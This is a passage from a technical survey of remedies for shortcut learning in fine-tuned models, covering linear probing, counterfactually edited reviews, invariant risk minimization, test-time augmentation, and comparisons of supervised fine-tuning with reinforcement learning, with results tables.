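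Kumar and colleagues compared three ways of adapting a pretrained model on ten distribution shifts, all involving images. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution and 59.3% out of distribution. Training only the last layer gave 82.9% and 66.2%, and training the last layer first and then the whole model gave 85.7% and 68.9%. Full fine-tuning did better than training only the last layer on the two shifted tests that most resembled the training data.

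The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning shifted the features of familiar inputs only about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones. But training the last layer first cut both shifts by more than 90%, as the theory predicts.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extended the analysis to language models. It found that training the last layer first also makes that layer's weights larger, which further reduces the change in the features. The paper also covers LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small number of added parameters. The original problem is less relevant to chatbots that answer in text, because their fine-tuning usually starts from the pretrained output layer instead of a random one.

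### Editing examples to reverse the label

Developers can create exceptions to a shortcut instead of relying on those that happen to be in the data. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to reverse the opinion in a film review while changing as little as possible. In one review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a remark about a scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Any director's name in the review stays the same, so it now appears in both a positive and a negative review.

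The table compares BERT with a simple word-counting classifier. The edited test reviews all have the opposite label from their originals.

| Training reviews | Word counts, original test | Word counts, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
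| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

Words such as "horror" and "romantic" no longer predicted a review's sentiment, because workers had left them in place when editing the reviews. But testing on edited reviews favours models trained on edits by the same group of workers. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits left detectable patterns.

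Reviews from other sources are a better test. With 3,400 training reviews, replacing half of the originals with edited versions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Both training sets had the same number of reviews, but the edited ones took more work, about five minutes per edit. Kaushik and colleagues didn't report how a model trained on all 19,000 originals performs on these sources.

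*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied edits, which worked better than the manual ones in some settings. But Alavi cites later work that found edited data ineffective or even harmful.

### Cues that work in every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses differences between groups of training data, called environments. It favours cues that predict the label equally well in each group. The usual version minimizes

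Σ over environments e of [ R_e + λ (dR_e / dw)² ]

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w, which stays fixed at 1, multiplies all the model's scores. If changing w would reduce the loss in one environment, the model is too confident or not confident enough there, and the penalty rises. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the director's name indicates the right opinion in 70% of reviews on one website and 90% on another, while the wording indicates it in 80% of reviews on both. Either cue used alone gives the same average loss, so ordinary training does not favor the wording. A classifier using only the name would have 80% confidence, which is too high for the first website and too low for the second. Its penalty, before multiplying by λ, is about 0.019 on each website, compared with zero for a classifier using only the wording.

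*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested IRM on three text datasets with three ways of creating a shortcut. When the shortcut was reversed at test time, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data where the shortcut still worked, IRM did worse than ordinary training by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

They also tested a shortcut that occurs naturally, the link between gender and profession in online biographies. They made the task harder by giving a quarter of the examples the wrong label. In ten tests, each with two professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% when the link was reversed.

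In another test, they added Morgan Freeman's name mainly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mainly to negative ones.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM with a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the opinion | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name misleads | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews. A weaker penalty slightly raised overall accuracy on the shifted test but left the model more sensitive to the names.

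These experiments favour IRM, because Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately varied the shortcut's strength between environments. If the name is equally misleading on both websites, IRM can't detect the shortcut. The team cites a 2021 study that found little benefit when MultiNLI's existing genres served as environments, and a larger benefit when researchers had built the environments around a known bias. The 2026 study also trained only the last layer of a small model, DistilBERT, so it doesn't show how IRM would work when a large model is fully fine-tuned.

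### Averaging over edited inputs

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require retraining the model. It edits an input to create one version for each value of a known shortcut, then averages the model's predictions across these versions.

In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the user gives an opinion about it. Suppose the model should assign the better of two solutions a 60% probability of being correct and the worse one 40%, but the user's opinion shifts the model's log-odds up or down by 2.

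| Solution | User approves | User is unsure | User disapproves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 92% | 60% | 17% | 56% |
| Worse | 83% | 40% | 8% | 44% |

Without averaging, the worse solution scores higher than the better one if the user approves of the worse and disapproves of the better. Averaging ranks the better solution higher whatever the user wrote. Matton and colleagues proved that, under their model of the shortcut, any fixed set of weights preserves this order, although the probabilities may be inaccurate.

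They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, the models on average scored a randomly chosen correct solution above an incorrect one only 11% of the time when the opinions were mostly misleading. Averaging raised this to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The remaining errors may mean that these models weren't very good at checking mathematics in the first place. On a task of telling attorneys from paralegals, where gender was the shortcut, the same measure rose only from 76% to 79%.

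The gains were larger for models fine-tuned to rely on the shortcut, and sometimes matched those from training on balanced data. But averaging takes several queries per input, and the editor must change the shortcut without changing anything else.

### Fixing some shortcuts and leaving others

A developer may know about only some of a model's shortcuts. Breaking the link between one cue and the answer can then make the model get some answers wrong that it previously got right, as in the earlier example with three cues. Alavi measured this with photographs of land and water birds in which both the background and a watermark predicted the type of bird.

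Training on images with edited backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Editing both the background and the watermark raised the worst group's accuracy to 98.2%. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, fixing four gave no protection against the other four, and accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only those other four were misleading.

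Faulty edits can undo much of the gain. When 5% of the edits replaced the bird with the other type but kept the old label, the worst group's accuracy with edited backgrounds fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

The evidence on text comes from only one test. Training on twelve kinds of rewritten MultiNLI examples raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%. When a program chose among the rewrites based on the model's mistakes, accuracy reached only 62.8%. The only shortcuts the program confirmed involved style.

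### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training method may matter as well as the data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning when a task's rules change. In one task, a card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, so 2, 3, 4 and a king can be solved with 10 × 3 − 4 − 2. In the test, the model is told that a king counts as 13. That solution then fails, but 13 + 3 + 4 × 2 works.

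In the second task, the model follows directions through a city. It learns to answer with compass directions such as "north", then has to use relative ones such as "left". The table gives the percentage of games solved or steps taken correctly under the changed rules. Each task had a text version and an image version, and both methods used the same amount of computation.

| Task | Before further training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
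|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly made the 11-billion-parameter Llama model worse at following new rules. Reinforcement learning helped, but the gains were modest, at least in the card game, where the model still failed about 85% of the time. The gains also depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from an automatic checker. In the text game, the gain was 6.0 points with ten checks but only 0.5 points with one.

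Reinforcement learning also needed some supervised fine-tuning first, because the base model's answers were too disorganized to score. If this fine-tuning went on too long, reinforcement learning couldn't undo the damage.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of supervised fine-tuning's failure to generalize to fixed prompts. For example, if a king counts as 10 in every training example, a model can ignore the sentence in the prompt that states this rule. They found that supervised fine-tuning with varied prompts and written reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning on changed instructions and on harder problems.

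*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons differed in how long they trained the models and whether the examples included long chains of thought. Many also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is different from whether it gained new ones that generalize.

The most detailed reply is *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions did worse, but it used only one solution per question, while reinforcement learning generated eight.

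When Hou and colleagues matched the number of correct solutions used in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, at about 39,000, supervised fine-tuning did almost as well. Adding incorrect solutions, for a total of about 138,000, eliminated the remaining difference, and the best mixture did better than reinforcement learning. The larger datasets also covered more of the rare solution methods, which the researchers think explains the improvement. But the number of examples grew along with the variety of methods, so the two effects are hard to separate.

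This doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because 90% of the best mixture came from a model that had already been trained with it. Answer format may also account for some of the differences. One supervised model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. Such a low score suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find the model's answer.

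Other work still favours reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that it consistently beat supervised fine-tuning in legal translation. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that it made models less likely to copy frequent training patterns when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways. Reinforcement learning also worked better on NoisyBench's distractors. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap between the two methods in vision-language models by filtering the supervised data. So reinforcement learning often generalizes better in practice, but its advantage depends heavily on the data used for each method.

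### More varied instructions

Fine-tuning on many kinds of instructions seems to help with unseen tasks. Chu and colleagues cite FLAN, an earlier project in which this significantly improved performance on tasks left out of fine-tuning. But adding datasets can also add tasks similar to the test tasks, and pretraining may already have covered some of the test tasks.

Lin and colleagues provide more direct evidence that varying the prompts themselves helps. Like other kinds of variety, this helps only if it breaks the misleading link. For example, stating in a thousand different ways that a king counts as 10 would not break it. The public collection FlanV2 contains many tasks, yet Shaib and colleagues found signs that models trained on it still linked sentence structure to topic.

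### Which remedies require a known shortcut

Averaging over edited inputs requires the developer to name the shortcut and list its possible values. Adversarial training and retraining on AddSent require the developer to choose at least one type of attack to train on, and they protect less well against other types. Methods that reweight groups of examples often need labels showing which examples contradict the shortcut. Delzer and Bender found that this requirement limits the use of these methods, because such labels are rarely available and automatic tools do not supply them reliably.

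The other remedies don't require a named shortcut, but each needs something else.

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Longer fine-tuning or data from related tasks | Some exceptions to the shortcut in the fine-tuning data |
| Training the last layer first | Good pretrained features |
| Edits that reverse the label | Editors who know what should determine the answer |
| IRM | Environments in which the shortcut's strength differs |
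| Reinforcement learning | A reliable way to score answers |
| More varied instructions | Variation in the part of the prompt that the model would otherwise ignore |

The division is less clear in practice, because researchers can more easily build useful environments or choose useful variation when they already suspect a particular shortcut. Alavi cites a 2022 result that rules out a fully automatic solution. No method can always identify the shortcut from the training data alone, because two different causal explanations can produce exactly the same data but imply that different features will remain reliable.
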